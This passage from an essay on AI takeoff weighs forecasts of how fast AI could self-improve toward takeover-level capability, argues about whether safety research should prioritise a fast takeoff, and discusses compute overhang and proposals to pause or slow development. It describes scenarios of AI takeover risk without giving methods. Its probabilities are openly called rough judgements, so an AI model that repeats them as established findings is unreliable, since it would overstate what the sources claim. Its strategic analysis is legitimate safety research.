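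Kokotajlo trusts the model even less on takeoff speed than on dates. He wrote in December 2025 that he expected little new evidence about speed in the following year, and that disputes over how to model a takeoff mattered more than the exact value of any parameter. The project's earlier forecasts support the second point. When the project replaced the model behind *AI 2027*, the median takeoff got longer, mainly because it changed how it estimated the strength of AI's self-improvement.

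The forecasts are good evidence that informed people take a takeoff of a year or two seriously, but they are poor evidence for any particular probability. Sarma and colleagues recommend using them to choose which scenarios to prepare for, and deciding in advance which signs would prompt a change of plan. One sign they give as an example is AI doing more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure for the share of work that AI completes with only high-level supervision had reached 26 percent by August 2026, though it may not measure the same thing.

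### Preparing for the fast case

Because of this uncertainty, Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that technical safety researchers should mostly prepare for a fast takeoff, but that people choosing a broader strategy should not assume one is coming.

They give this advice on research because other people will do much less of it if the takeoff is fast. In a slow takeoff, the danger would look imminent for years, and society might do hundreds of times as much safety work as it had done before. In a fast one, there would be little time to add to the work already done.

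Suppose a fast takeoff would get 100 units of safety work in total and a slow one 10,000, and that the value of one more unit falls in proportion to the total. An extra unit is then worth 100 times as much in the fast case. If p is the probability of a fast takeoff, preparing for it is the better choice when

p × 1/100 > (1 − p) × 1/10,000

This holds whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1 percent. Lifland's 30 percent for a passage of under a year is far above that, so the conclusion would hold even if this forecast were ten times too high.

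The assumption about returns matters more. If extra work doesn't lose value so quickly as the total grows, a fast takeoff has to be more likely before it deserves priority:

| Value of an extra unit in the slow case, relative to the fast case | Probability of a fast takeoff above which preparing for it pays |
|---|---|
| One hundredth | 1 percent |
| One tenth | 9 percent |
| One third | 25 percent |
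| The same | 50 percent |

A reader of the essay asked whether the conclusion also depends on how likely success already is in each kind of takeoff. For example, if making AI safe takes at least 1,000 units, 101 units achieve no more than 100. Someone replied that this does call for an adjustment, but only a modest one, because nobody has robust arguments about how hard the problem is.

A simple calculation supports the reply. Suppose safety work succeeds only when it reaches some unknown total between 1 and 1,000,000 units, and every tenfold range is equally likely to contain that total. The next unit then has about a 0.07 percent chance of being decisive at 100 units (the fast case) and a 0.0007 percent chance at 10,000 (the slow case). The ratio is again 100. But if we knew that the total lay between 1,000 and 100,000 units, the next unit would have no chance of being decisive in the fast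 case and about a 0.002 percent chance in the slow one. The case for preparing for a fast takeoff therefore depends on not knowing how hard the problem is.

Early work may also be useless, because today's researchers don't know what the eventual system will be like. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that researchers in a slow takeoff would know much more, which could make their work several times as valuable. This strengthens the case for waiting for someone who can save money and spend it during a slow takeoff. If a unit of later work is worth five times as much, the threshold rises from 1 percent to about 5 percent. If early work is also only a tenth as useful in a fast takeoff as the original example assumed, the threshold reaches 33 percent, slightly above Lifland's probability.

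Nobody knows whether those two adjustments are the right size. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. Gan adds that later research may be more productive and has less time to go out of date, but waiting leaves earlier systems unprotected.

The value of early work depends on whether the takeoff is gradual or discrete, as well as on how long it takes. In a fast but gradual takeoff, the decisive system would probably be developed from systems that researchers can already study, so much of their early work should still apply, whereas in a discrete takeoff a new method might make that work obsolete. The argument for early work is therefore strongest for a fast, gradual takeoff, and for research that doesn't depend on one particular design.

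### Choices that change the speed

Technical researchers can treat the speed of takeoff as fixed because their work probably won't change it much, but some decisions by governments, funders and AI companies could make a fast takeoff more or less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that someone who assumes a fast takeoff will overlook this influence, and that people who have any should generally push for a slow one.

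They gave the example of AI that imitates the structure of the brain. Such a system might be harder to understand and control than one with a clearer design. For the same reason, it might be worse at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. With invented numbers for the risk of catastrophe, the brain-like design can be worse in both kinds of takeoff and still be the safer choice:

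| | Clearer design | Brain-like design |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a fast takeoff | 50 percent | 20 percent |
| Risk if the takeoff is fast | 60 percent | 70 percent |
| Risk if the takeoff is slow | 30 percent | 35 percent |
| Overall risk | 45 percent | 42 percent |

Someone sure of a fast takeoff would compare only the 60 and 70 percent figures and choose the clearer design. Cotton-Barratt and Ord preferred the brain-like design only tentatively. They also worried that people who warn about self-improving AI might advertise its power and encourage others to build it.

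Most published forecasts don't help with such decisions. Sarma and colleagues note that an official who is given a 20 percent chance of some event learns little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. They want forecasters to estimate how their results would change under different policies.

### An early takeoff and a fast one

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that the comparison between early and late dates is less one-sided than Cotton-Barratt and Ord's reasoning might suggest. That reasoning seems to favor early dates because less safety work will have been done if human-level AI arrives soon. The paper compares how much good a given effort would do if AI research became fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is.

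An early takeoff probably leaves more risk for any one person to reduce, because fewer people will be working on the problem. A later one gives the field time to build up money, staff and knowledge. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At those rates, its resources would grow to between two and six times their size from 2027 to 2035.

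Forethought also estimates how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover. It puts this value 30 to 50 percent higher if an intelligence explosion happens in 2035 than if it happens in 2027, mainly because an early explosion is more likely to leave a few people with extreme power. It also estimates that the value is 55 to 90 percent higher for 2035 than for 2045, mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's would probably have more influence by 2045. On the first estimate, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035 is worth as much as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027.

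Forethought concludes that work against AI takeover probably achieves the most if full automation is two to ten years away. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should lean towards the early end of that range. Funders should lean towards the late end, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. Efforts to improve the future in other ways probably achieve the most if automation is more than ten years away.

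Forethought calls this a rough research note, and its percentages are judgements that depend partly on political values. The distinction between people and money seems sounder, because a trained researcher can start today, while a new institute may need years to produce anything.

The date of takeoff and its speed are probably related, but forecasters disagree about how. Forethought expects later takeoffs to be slower. AI is likely to automate software research, where progress is quick, before it expands chip production, which is slower. If every step is hard, human-level AI will also arrive later and improve more slowly afterwards. The AI Futures Project's model shows the same pattern. Among its simulations that produced a superhuman coder in 2027, 35 percent had doublings that shortened at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* model, compared with 17 percent of all simulations.

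Kokotajlo wasn't sure this was right. He thought a late takeoff might be extremely fast, because the world would have accumulated vast amounts of compute by the time somebody found a method that worked. That is most plausible if progress depends on a new idea, as in a discrete takeoff.

Differing definitions can hide the relationship between when people expect artificial general intelligence and how long they expect takeoff to last. Cotra notes on Planned Obsolescence that people who expect artificial general intelligence within a year or two often mean a milder version of it. They then seem to expect a long takeoff, but part of that time is the wait for what other people would call human-level AI.

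### Starting sooner to go slower

If unused compute makes a late takeoff faster, developing AI sooner might make the takeoff slower. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that many people at the company thought an early, slow takeoff was safest. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents the strongest case its two writers could make for this view, though neither fully accepts it.

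The essay's case starts from the compute overhang, the existing chips that developers could suddenly put to use. If the compute available for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year and a government bans larger runs for two years, the first run after the ban could be 16 times as large as the last one before it. Without the ban, developers would have gone through the sizes in between. The essay also argues that an agreement to go slowly is easier to reach while the frontier consists of only a few Western companies, most of which accept that AI is risky.

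The essay adds that a month during the takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems and governments can see what they are regulating. One commenter guessed that faster development now might remove six months before the takeoff and add three months during it. Another thought time during a takeoff was ten times as valuable for safety research as time before it. If both guesses are right, the three months gained would be worth five times as much as the six months lost. If time during a takeoff were only twice as valuable, the gain would just equal the loss.

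The most direct objection in the comments is that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. Its speed depends mostly on the technology, and a company can more easily make takeoff start sooner than make it last longer. Another commenter imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, a fast takeoff is possible and safety is very hard, so faster development cuts the chance of survival from 1 percent to zero. In the other, unused compute matters a lot, and faster development raises the chance from 5 percent to 50. Averaged across both worlds, faster development raises the chance from 3 percent to 25, but almost all of that gain comes from the assumed jump from 5 to 50, for which the commenter gave no evidence.

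Faster development also doesn't necessarily use up the overhang, because impressive products attract investment, and companies spend much of it on more chips. One reader suggested slowing chip production instead, since a few participants could hold back its fragile supply chain, which spans several countries. The argument about coordination has weakened too, now that Chinese models trail American ones by an average of seven months.

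Kokotajlo wants to slow AI development. In August 2026 he told Lawfare about *AI 2040*, a scenario he and his colleagues wrote as a recommendation. In it, the United States and China agree to stop racing and open their AI research to each other's scrutiny. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, rather than in 2030 as it would have at full speed. He has since come to think that serious American regulation should come before the agreement, because it would make China more likely to join.

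He and the supporters of an early start agree that time late in a takeoff is especially valuable, but he proposes gaining it by limiting what companies may do. The AI Futures Project proposes, for example, that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Such a rule would have the most effect in a fast takeoff, when nine months makes the largest difference to a model's ability. It would have little downside if AI improved slowly.

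Gan's model of a single AI developer suggests that a delay needn't create a dangerous overhang. In the model, compute quadruples during a one-year pause, and quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research. If the developer then goes back to spending half its compute on research, it advances twice as fast as it would have at the same stage without the pause. If a rule limits research to an eighth of its compute, the developer follows its original path exactly one year late and can spend the rest on safety and customers.

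In a scenario where developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, Gan calculates that a developer could reduce that chance to 8 percent by first doing only safety research, then following its original path while devoting its spare compute to safety. This result assumes that safety research is productive enough to keep the monthly risk below a fixed limit, and that the developer can delay without losing its lead to a rival.
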